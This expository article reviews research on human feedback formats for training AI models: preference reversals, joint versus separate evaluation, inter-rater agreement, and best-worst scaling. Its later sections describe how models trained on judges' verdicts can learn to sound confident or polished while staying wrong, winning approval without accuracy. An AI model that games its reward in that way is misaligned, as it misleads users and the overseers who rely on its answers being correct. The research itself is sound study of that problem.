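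Students choosing between a safe bet and a long shot picked the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal. The opposite inconsistency was rare, and 83% of the students never showed it. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals, because students reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices contradicted their choices. The reversals also persisted in a follow-up where 14 students played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel. Even after several chances to reconsider, they priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

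One explanation for why people price bets differently from how they choose between them is that a price is an amount of money, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it down for the odds and the possible loss. Choosing has no such starting point. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. The size of the possible losses predicted only which bet people chose, while the relative size of the prizes predicted only what they would pay.

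However, scoring an answer from 1 to 7 differs from setting a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic report that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depend mainly on the probabilities, as choices do. So the gambling experiments show that the form of a reply can reverse a preference, but they don't imply that ratings of AI answers will contradict comparisons. They are more relevant when judges are asked for dollar amounts, as in Whitfill and Slocum's study, although a judge pricing an explanation of the seasons has no prize money to use as a starting point.

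### The most important attribute counts for more in a choice

Suppose an accurate translation service charges $40 a page and a less accurate one charges $20. In what psychologists call a matching task, people aren't shown the $40 and fill in the price that would make the two services equally attractive. Someone who writes $30 has implied that they would prefer the less accurate service if the accurate one charged $40. Yet the same person may well pick the accurate service when asked to choose between the two at $40 and $20.

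This invented case illustrates the prominence effect, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988) introduced in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*. The attribute that people consider most important influences their choices more than their matching judgments. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that this happens because people give the main attribute more weight when their goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

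In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) found that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when choosing than when matching, with ratings in between. Judgments of how strongly people preferred one option to another followed the same pattern as choices, which suggests that a scale from "A much better" to "B much better" is closer to a choice than to a pair of ratings.

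If judges consider accuracy the most important quality of an answer, the prominence effect should make comparisons favour accuracy more than ratings do. But this helps only judges who can tell which answer is more accurate.

### Options seen together or alone

Ratings and comparisons usually differ in both the kind of reply the judge gives and the number of answers the judge sees at once. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) calls the kind of reply the evaluation scale and the way options are presented the evaluation mode. The mode is joint when people see the options side by side and separate when they see them one at a time.

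In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer for a fictional computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and the rest saw only one. To isolate the effect of evaluation mode, Hsee had every student answer on the same scale, the salary they would pay.

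| | Experienced candidate | Candidate with high grades |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw only one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The experienced candidate's $2,000 lead in joint evaluation could be due to chance, but the shift between the two modes was too large for that. Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. The students knew that 4.9 out of 5 was excellent, but few knew whether 10 or 70 programs was a lot. Those who saw only one candidate therefore relied on the grades. Those who saw both could see that one had seven times as much experience, so they gave experience more weight.

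Evaluating options separately can lead people to value less over more. In a study by Hsee (1998), people who saw only one set of dinnerware judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set containing the same 24, another 7 intact pieces and a few broken ones. The order reversed when people saw both sets, because they could then see that the larger set included everything in the smaller one.

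The evaluation mode may even account for some reversals that psychologists had attributed to the scale. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports experiments in which people either chose between risky and safer gambles or priced them. Seeing the gambles together or separately affected which kind people preferred. Within each mode, choosing and pricing ranked the gambles in the same order.

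### Two opposed predictions for AI answers

Joint evaluation could make judges more accurate. A judge who sees only the polished explanation of the seasons may find nothing wrong with it. If the judge also sees the plain explanation, they can tell that the two give different causes and can't both be right. Accuracy is hard to evaluate in a single answer on an unfamiliar subject, so the evaluability hypothesis predicts that it will affect judgments more when answers are compared.

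The same reasoning applies to irrelevant features. A judge reading one answer may not know whether 60 words is long for the question, but next to a 30-word answer it looks thorough. If both answers are correct, or contain the same error, style may be the only visible difference. Comparing them would then give more influence to an irrelevant feature that a judge reading either answer alone would hardly notice.

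The hypothesis doesn't settle which tendency is stronger. It assumes that people know which direction is better on each attribute, as the students knew that more experience is better. But a judge who sees that two answers disagree may not know which one is right. Someone who remembers that Australia has summer in December can use the contradiction to reject the polished answer, while someone who can't resolve it may fall back on polish. An astronomer would reject the polished answer without seeing the other one.

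The difference between the modes should also shrink when judges already have a standard to judge against. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two business-school applicants with test scores of 610 and 590. Evaluators who know nothing about the test should rate the applicants about the same when they see each one separately. If they know that the average is 600, they should rate one as good and the other as bad. By analogy, a reference answer or a description of what earns each score might give someone rating a single AI answer some of the benefits of a comparison.

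### Ratings and comparisons of AI answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings and comparisons of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared the same answers in 500 pairs, with a tie button marked "use sparingly". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, did both tasks on a much larger set. To compare the formats, Bansal and colleagues turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5, for example, counted as preferred to one rated 4.

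In the study, the two formats disagreed on about 60% of pairs, for both people and the AI judge. But most of those disagreements involved a tie in one format and a winner in the other.

| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | People, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, about 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict, including ties in both | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

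When people judged, the formats picked opposite winners in about one pair in seven. Many of the ties come from the rating scale. About 80% of the ratings were above 4, so many answers shared a score. Rounding the average of three workers' ratings creates more ties, because averages of 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5.

The reversals still matter, because the two formats teach a reward model to prefer opposite answers in those pairs. In the human data, both formats produced a winner in 41.5% of pairs, and the winners differed in about a third of these. The reversals tended to involve answers with closer ratings. Their average gap was 1.28 points, compared with 1.58 when the formats agreed on a winner.

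It is less clear that the format caused the disagreement. Different workers rated and compared the answers, so the study, unlike the gambling experiments, doesn't show individuals contradicting themselves. Bansal and colleagues also checked how often one worker's comparison matched the combined verdict of three others, and found 62.7% agreement, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time, so the formats disagreed about as much as workers did when they all used comparisons. Combined verdicts should be steadier than one worker's, so the format may still have had some effect, but the 60% figure doesn't isolate it.

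In a smaller test in the appendix, Bansal and colleagues separated the effect of evaluation mode from that of scale. They collected scores from 1 to 7 for both answers in a pair shown together, but didn't specify whether people or an AI judge gave them. The preferences from these scores differed from those of the separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons, even though the scale was the same. The evaluability hypothesis would predict this difference, but the study didn't repeat the separate ratings to measure how much they would vary between rounds. In Wang and colleagues' study, the same judges saw both answers while rating and then comparing them, and their ratings and comparisons agreed much more closely.

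### Which format favours dense answers?

The abstract of *Peering Through Preferences* gives an example of judges noticing different things in each format, with people rating denser answers higher but preferring accuracy when they compare answers. The detailed examples in the appendix suggest the opposite.

In one example, the model had to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words about two people peeling something. Both answers broke the rules. One was short, and the other was a longer story that gave away the answer to its own question. Two of the three workers who compared them preferred the story, and one of these two called the short answer "kind of boring in comparison". The workers who rated the answers separately gave the short one a combined score of 4 and the story a 2, citing the story's length and other broken rules.

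In another example, the task was to use a supplied text to say what the video game series Age of Empires is. One answer summarized the text, while the other copied it until the answer was cut off mid-sentence. All three workers who compared the answers preferred the copy because it contained more information. But the summary came out ahead by 5 to 4 in separate ratings, where one worker gave the copy a 2 because it "simply copies the input".

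In both cases, the workers who saw one answer checked it against the instructions, while those who saw two paid more attention to how the answers differed. This fits the prediction that comparisons magnify visible differences. But these are selected examples, and the larger dataset shows no preference for longer answers in either format. In the human comparisons, preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words. The format also made no difference when an error was obvious. The model was asked for Manchester United's leading goal scorer and answered Wayne Rooney in one reply and the fictitious "Sir. Ralph Chapman" in another. The workers who compared the replies chose Rooney, and in separate ratings the Rooney reply scored 7 and the Chapman reply 1.

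### Training and testing in the same format

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the feedback format affects which answers a reward model selects. They had too few human judgments for training, so they trained two reward models on GPT-3.5's labels, one on ratings and the other on comparisons. Each model then picked the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new prompts. People used both formats to judge the selected answers against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The table shows how many percentage points each reward model added to Alpaca-7B's win rate.

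| How people judged the answers | Reward model trained on ratings | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | +5.3 | +11.2 |
| Ratings | +5.0 | +4.3 |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each reward model does better when answers are judged in the format it was trained on. When the judges are people, this is clear only in the first row. When people rated the answers, the two reward models were 0.7 points apart, too small a gap to establish a lead with 553 prompts.

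The pattern is stronger when GPT-3.5 is also the evaluator. With a different type of reward model, training on comparisons led by 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5 compared answers, and training on ratings led by 47.7% to 42.0% when it rated them. Both leads persisted after Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into winners and losers and trained both reward models with the same loss, so the choice of loss function doesn't explain them. When they trained Alpaca-7B itself on the answers each reward model selected, each version again did better in its own format, but only by about a point.

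GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the verdicts in these tests, so the results may partly reflect one model's tendencies. Even so, a developer who compares two feedback formats but uses only one of them for the final evaluation may give that format an advantage. A better score also doesn't mean the selected answers were more accurate, because the study didn't measure accuracy separately.

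### Changing the question or training the judge

If judgments depend on the question, developers might be able to steer them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people compare paths in a simple driving game. Each move subtracted one point, each coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. People saw only a short clip of each path, so a path could score higher within its clip but leave the vehicle badly placed to reach the goal.

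The control group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" Two other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Each group had nine people. The question about immediate outcomes had a small but statistically significant effect, making people pay slightly more attention to the points within the clip. The question about decision-making had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. In a version of the game with random teleporting tunnels, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" had no significant effect on the standard it was meant to promote. Instead, it significantly shifted people towards judging the quality of the decisions, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had not intended.

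Training people to use a particular standard worked better. In groups of ten, people learned to calculate either the points within a clip or how far a path fell short of the best possible play. Both groups then followed the standard they had learned much more closely than the control group did. When people learned a standard in one game and judged paths in another, those trained to count points still followed it, but those trained to calculate the shortfall showed no significant shift and reported more difficulty staying focused.

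Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then learned a reward from each set of judgments and computed the best way to play the game under it. Judgments from the reworded questions led to near-perfect play more often than those of the control group in the original game. But when people had learned to count points and judged paths in the same game, their judgments produced worse results than the control group's, even though they had followed their training. So judges can apply a standard consistently and still give the learning algorithm a worse signal.

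These people judged moves in a game they had just learned, not written answers. The experiment shows that wording can matter, but it doesn't show whether asking "Which answer is more accurate?" would keep a chatbot from learning to be persuasive instead of correct.

### What people ask for and what they reward

Asking people directly what they value produces yet another set of preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared stated priorities with ratings in PRISM, the dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues also used. PRISM's 1,396 participants first scored the importance of qualities such as factuality, safety and creativity. They then held conversations in which up to four models answered the same opening prompt, and rated each reply from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 of these ratings but did not train a chatbot on them.

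Length was the feature most strongly associated with the ratings, although the survey had no question about it. Among replies to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, after adjusting for other measured features and the model that wrote the reply. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower.

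This seems to conflict with Bansal and colleagues' data, which showed no length preference. Their answers all came from one model, while the PRISM replies came from 21. When PRISM participants rated two replies from the same model later in a conversation, the association with length fell to 1.8 points but didn't disappear.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether people who cared more about a quality gave higher ratings to replies that had more of it. They measured factuality by counting numbers and capitalized words, and creativity by the variety of vocabulary. Across seven such measures, people's stated priorities made no detectable difference on average. But people who cared more about a quality did favour the models that other participants considered strong on it. Their stated priorities were therefore meaningful, even though they didn't correspond to features a program could easily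 count.

The length of a reply may affect how people judge its other qualities. Participants judged the longer replies they chose to be more factual and informative. Those replies may have contained more information, and the study didn't independently check their accuracy, so it can't show whether participants reasonably preferred detail or were swayed by length itself. In either case, a developer who asks for a "factuality" rating could end up rewarding length.

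People's written comments revealed more about their preferences about length than their importance scores did. People who asked for shorter answers in some conversations gave length less weight in others, and the association held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations. But the comments added little to a model that used everyone's ratings. The model correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of replies it had not seen, and adding a person's comments on length and formatting from their other conversations improved this by only 0.13 percentage points.

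## Which formats give the most consistent judgments?

Many researchers prefer comparisons to ratings because they expect people to find choosing between two outputs easier than scoring one. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) criticise "blanket statements" in favour of comparisons and say that hardly anyone had tested which format people use more reliably. Studies with human raters haven't shown that one format is more reliable in general, partly because they measure agreement in different ways.

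### How to measure agreement

If two judges agree on 70% of items, that means more on a five-point scale than in a forced choice between two answers, because they would agree less often by chance. If all options were used equally, random verdicts would agree 50% of the time in a forced choice, 33% with a tie option added, and 20% on a five-point scale. Figures that give half credit when only one of the two verdicts is a tie, like those of Bansal and colleagues, can't be compared with forced-choice figures either.

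Krippendorff's alpha corrects for chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In the example, 70% agreement gives an alpha of 0.40 with two equally used options and 0.55 with three. For ratings, researchers usually also weight each disagreement by its size. If they square the difference, a 5 against a 4 counts as 1 and a 5 against a 1 counts as 16.

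The correction depends on how often judges use each option. If two judges each pick the longer answer 90% of the time, they would disagree on only 18% of pairs by chance. Agreement of 85% then gives an alpha of 0.17, compared with 0.70 if they used both options equally often.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people labelled texts. Human alpha averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven. Alpha also depends on the items, because even careful judges disagree more about answers of nearly equal quality, so a fair comparison of two formats must use the same items for both.

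Measuring a judge's consistency over time requires asking the same question more than once. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again after a delay with the order reversed. No repeated rating differed from the first by more than one point.

### Ratings and comparisons of translations

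The best-known evidence against comparisons comes from *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018). In the study, 16 students rated 800 machine translations of TED talks from 1 to 5, while 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with a "no preference" option. A quarter of the items appeared twice. The table gives the alpha between judges.

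| Judgments included | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All, as given | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| All, with each judge's ratings standardised | 0.28 | – |
| Only the most self-consistent judges | 0.51 (8 of 16 judges) | 0.39 (5 of 14 judges) |
| Only the less disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |

Standardising a rating means subtracting the judge's average rating and dividing by the standard deviation of that judge's ratings. This puts strict and lenient judges on the same scale. Comparisons have no equivalent correction. The last two rows also use standardised ratings.

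Kreutzer and colleagues (2020) argue that the usual preference for comparisons is wrong for translation, citing agreement between judges of 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for comparisons. But those figures exclude inconsistent judges, who made up half of those who rated and nearly two thirds of those who compared. With no exclusions the formats tie, and when disputed translations are removed instead of inconsistent judges, comparisons come out slightly ahead. Judges were also more consistent with their own earlier judgments when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), though with so few people that difference could be due to chance.

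The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, scoring them 5.7 and 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. Raters struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and those who compared had trouble when both translations were similarly bad.

Kreutzer and colleagues also trained a translation system on each kind of feedback and measured its quality with BLEU, which scores overlap with a human translation. Ratings raised the score from 27.0 to 28.1, and comparisons raised it to 27.8. The researchers attribute the advantage to the greater reliability of ratings, but their simulation casts doubt on this. When a program supplied the feedback by checking translations against human ones, the score was 28.2 with ratings and 27.8 with comparisons, so the gap was nearly the same without any human inconsistency. Training only on the ratings of the most self-consistent judges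 left the score at 28.1.

In a newer study, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) kept the judges constant as well as the items. The same three professional translators judged each translation in three formats. In the first, they marked the errors in one translation by type and severity. In the second, they marked errors in two translations side by side. In the third, they only said which of the two was better, and whether it was much better. Song and colleagues reduced every result to one of three verdicts (first better, tie, second better) before computing alpha.

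| Format | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation at a time | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors, side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better translation | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing between translations raised agreement by only 0.01 to 0.02, though Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Agreement rose most clearly when translators marked errors in German translations shown side by side. Seeing translations side by side also made individual translators more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in both 67.5% of the time, compared with 26.8% when they saw the translations separately.

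People using ordinary ratings agree much more on other tasks. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of AI judges, nine people also rated AI responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. Correlation ignores differences in how strict raters are, so this figure isn't directly comparable with alpha, but it makes a general rule against ratings hard to defend.

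### Picking the best and worst

Best–worst scaling gives the strongest results for relative judgments. People see several items, usually four, and pick the best and the worst. If someone shown A, B, C and D picks A as best and D as worst, those two choices settle five of the six comparisons, all but B against C. An item's score is the percentage of times people picked it as best minus the percentage of times they picked it as worst.

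Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used both methods to measure how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases sounded. They collected 20 ratings per term on a nine-point scale and the same total number of best–worst judgments. They split each set of judgments into random halves, computed scores from each half and checked how well the two rankings matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with about 30% as many judgments.

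The gap was much wider for difficult items. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlations were 0.79 and 0.17. Workers also gave a different score in 37% of cases when they rated a term a second time, a few minutes to a few days later.

These correlations describe averages over many judgments, so they are weak evidence of how often two people would agree on one item. Ordinary agreement is also a poor measure for best–worst scaling because, as *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) points out, disagreement over two nearly equal items is useful in giving them similar scores. Kiritchenko and Mohammad also matched the number of judgments but not the effort they required. Reading four phrases takes seconds, but reading four long AI answers could take most of an hour.

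The advantage was smaller for chatbot replies. Santhanam and Shaikh assigned 40 crowd workers to each of four formats in *Towards Best Experiment Design for Evaluating Dialogue System Output* (2019). They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all variation in scores comes from the replies and not the judges. When workers judged how well replies fitted the conversation, the correlation was 0.77 with a six-point scale, 0.80 with ranking from best to worst, and 0.92 with scores relative to a human reply fixed at 100.

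The number 100 may partly explain that last figure. Workers' scores for readability and coherence correlated at only 0.1 on the six-point scale but at 0.79 with the fixed reference. Santhanam and Shaikh suspect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number you have just seen. If so, the reference raised agreement by making workers distinguish less between the two qualities.

*RankME* (2018) tested a method of the same name, which combines a reference score with a side-by-side view of all the outputs. Crowd workers judged three qualities of short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. When workers judged each quality in a separate task, their agreement on overall quality, measured by intraclass correlation, was 0.41 with a six-point scale, 0.60 with a reference score alone and 0.68 with RankME. The format made little difference for informativeness (whether the text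 was correct and complete), where the correlations were 0.78, 0.79 and 0.82. Separating the questions mattered about as much as changing the scale. When workers judged all three qualities at once on the six-point scale, agreement on overall quality was only 0.02.

### Less information, less noise

People don't compare two things by first scoring each one, so they can make different errors when comparing than when rating. Ratings therefore aren't necessarily as useful as comparisons, even though anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher.

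Suppose answer A is one point better than answer B, and every rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Two separate ratings put A ahead about 68% of the time. If a judge who sees both answers perceives the gap with an error whose standard deviation is only 1 point, the judge picks A 84% of the time. But a single choice doesn't show whether the gap is one point or three, and many choices can show it only if some judges disagree.

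Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, studied these errors in seven tasks, each with 100 crowd workers randomly assigned to give numbers or make comparisons. They converted the numbers into comparisons and, in the five tasks with known answers, counted how often each group got the order wrong, with ties as half an error.

| Task | Wrong order, comparisons | Wrong order, numbers |
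|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 18% |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 46% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% |
| Number of spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% |

Comparisons produced fewer errors than numerical answers in every task, and workers finished them faster. In the spelling task, the median time was 144 seconds for workers who made comparisons and 525 seconds for those who gave numbers.

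To find out when lower noise makes up for the lost information, Shah and colleagues analysed a model in which judgments have normally distributed errors. If n ratings cover d items equally, each item gets n/d ratings, and the average squared error of its estimated score is

error = σ² · d/n

where σ is the standard deviation of one rating's error. With enough comparisons, their error also shrinks in proportion to d/n. Collecting more judgments therefore improves both formats at the same rate, and the better one depends on how noisy each is. The theorem can't identify the exact point where comparisons become better, because its upper and lower limits for their error are at least 400,000 times apart. Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial of both formats on items with known answers.

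Their own data show why a trial is necessary. When they estimated scores from five workers per format, comparisons had about half the squared error of numbers for city distances (0.168 against 0.330). For spelling mistakes, the errors were nearly equal (0.358 for comparisons and 0.350 for numbers), although comparisons still gave the better ranking. Of these tasks, spelling is the closest to checking an AI answer for mistakes.

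### Does a judgment express a preference at all?

All these methods assume that judges have an opinion to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this, citing survey research from the 1960s in which people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. They sort judgments into four categories. To test these categories, they took 44 cases from PRISM in which one person had given the same reply to the same prompt two scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

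| Category | Source of the judgment | Suggested treatment | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The judge has no real opinion | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The judge forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The process fails, for example because the judge misreads the task | Fix the question or screen judges | 4 |
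| Genuine preference | The judge has a real attitude, which may still be unsettled | Train on it | 1 |

The person who gave the same greeting three very different scores fits the first category, and the person who wavered over the neutral reply about Kanye fits the second. An example of an artifact is a reply that just repeated the prompt, which one person scored 47 and later 1.

These shares describe only judgments already known to be inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of all feedback is empty. The sorting also relies on the researchers' view of which content could support an opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues report that every inconsistency about generic content was a non-attitude, but they had classified inconsistencies as non-attitudes, rather than constructed preferences, when there was no basis for an opinion.

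In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether wording changed people's harm scores. Among 281 pairs of scores for prompts they considered equivalent in meaning, 16.7% differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms. The same person gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown. The test covered only a few prompts, with three equivalent pairs.

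The most inconsistent judges also gave lower harm scores, so removing them raised the average score and changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The scale itself could explain part of that link, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Both datasets use scales that start at 0 or 1 and end at 100, so the study can't show whether comparisons would have produced fewer empty judgments.

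### When inconsistency is a weak preference

A judge who chooses A over B three times out of four may have only a weak preference for A. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this exactly, with a reward for A that is ln 3 (about 1.1) higher than B's. Discarding such judges as unreliable would remove information and leave only people with strong views.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. But they object that the model treats judges the same way when they have no opinion, or when their choice depends on something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers. Repeating a question with the order and wording changed can help distinguish these cases from a real preference. A judge with a weak preference for A should still favour A after the changes, while a judge who habitually picks the first answer will choose A in one order and B in the other.

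Judges who answer at random do limited harm in comparisons. If 80% of judges prefer A over B by nine to one and the other 20% flip a coin, A wins 82% of the time instead of 90%. Its reward lead falls from 2.2 to 1.5, but it stays ahead. Irrelevant influences that push many judges in the same direction are worse because they don't average out.

### Giving reliable judges more weight

Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering judges improves the trained model. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, tested weighting judgments by reliability instead of filtering out judges. Their method starts with a guess at the true verdict for each pair, estimates how often each judge matches those verdicts, and uses the estimates to revise the verdicts. It repeats the last two steps until the results settle, then drops pairs whose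 inferred verdict is a tie.

Pairs on which reliable judges agree count for more during training. The weighting formula that Huang and colleagues chose gives a unanimous vote among equally reliable judges a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 vote a weight of 0.51. On MultiPref, a dataset of human comparisons, the method classed 29% of pairs as ties, compared with 12% under equal weighting.

The gains were mostly modest. With DPO training on MultiPref, the method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on Arena-Hard from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered the rate of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 78.2% to 77.1%. Simply removing the judgments that people had marked as least confident raised Llama's rate to 45.2%, about half the gain. An AI judge decided these win rates, so they don't show that the models' answers became more accurate.

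### When everyone agrees on the wrong answer

Reliability weighting has no independent check on which verdict is true. Suppose the 60–40 split over the seasons recurs across many science questions, with the same minority checking the facts each time. The method would probably treat the majority's choices as correct, rate the fact-checkers as unreliable and reduce their influence.

Alpha can be misleading in the same way. Suppose 60% of judges choose a polished wrong answer, while the 40% who check facts choose the correct one. With the answers in random order, two judges disagree 48% of the time, so alpha is only 0.04. If the model then learns to write more polished wrong answers that persuade half of the fact-checkers, the split becomes 80–20, disagreement falls to 32% and alpha rises to 0.36. The judgments look more reliable, although the share of judges choosing the correct answer has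 halved.

People may also agree more easily about style than about substance. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, people agreed more about whether two responses had a similar form than about whether they had a similar meaning. A developer who picks a feedback format for its high agreement could therefore choose the one that draws the most attention to form. To detect this, the developer would need to include some answers known to be right or wrong and count how often judges approve of the wrong ones.

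## Why do people approve of convincing answers that are wrong?

Checking an answer takes much longer than reading it. A judge can read the polished explanation of the seasons in fifteen seconds, but finding out when the Earth is nearest the Sun takes a search and some thought. Judges with many answers to review therefore rely on cues that are quick to notice and often accompany accuracy: a confident tone, fluent prose, plenty of detail, or agreement with what the judge already believes.

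Relying on cues can be sensible at first. Suppose a model writes 50 confident answers, 40 of them right, and 50 hesitant answers, 20 of them right. A judge who approves every confident answer and rejects every hesitant one gives the correct verdict on 70 of the 100 answers without checking any of them. The judge approves 10 of the 40 wrong answers, a false approval rate of 25%.

Now suppose training on these verdicts makes the model sound confident every time but teaches it no new facts. It still gets 60 answers right, but the judge approves all 100, so the false approval rate rises to 100%. The judge is as careful as before, but confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

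People judging answers also treat agreement with their own beliefs as a sign that an answer is correct. Someone who is right about a subject nine times out of ten has good reason to distrust answers that contradict them, but the same habit will lead a person who learned at school that distance from the Sun causes the seasons to distrust the correct explanation.

### Confident answers and unnoticed errors

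In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how much factual errors affect people's overall ratings. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and most by four language models. One group of crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether it contained each of ten kinds of error, such as false statements, repetition or a refusal to do the task. Both groups saw two texts at a time but judged each one separately.

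Hosking and colleagues then estimated how much the overall rating fell when each kind of error was present. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors, and statements that misrepresented the user's request, lowered it much less. People may have cared little about such errors or not noticed them. The estimate for factual errors is also probably somewhat too low, because workers agreed less about them than about refusals, and unreliable error marks make any link with the ratings look weaker.

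Workers also had trouble judging accuracy separately from an answer's other qualities. As an attention check, the study included some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant to the request but should have been no less accurate, and the instructions told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole answer and let it influence how they judge each error.

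In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or assertively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers to estimate the true error rates. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding answers where the model refused the task.

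| Style of answer | Crowd workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers checked about 60 answers per style and had also designed the study, so their figures are rough. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be explained by a few disputed cases.

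The workers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they had little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of texts, and median pay was above £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for a list of possible errors.

Vocabulary affected the crowd workers' judgments of accuracy less than tone did. Other hidden instructions were to use either technical terms and long words or language suited to a child. The workers found factual errors about equally often in both kinds of answer, at 4.4% and 5.1%, while the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex answers.

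Answers that people rated as more assertive also received higher overall ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raises ratings, because good answers may strike people as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues trained no models, but they compared existing ones. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when their answers were rated equally good. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the two models differ in many other ways.

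### Answers that take the user's side

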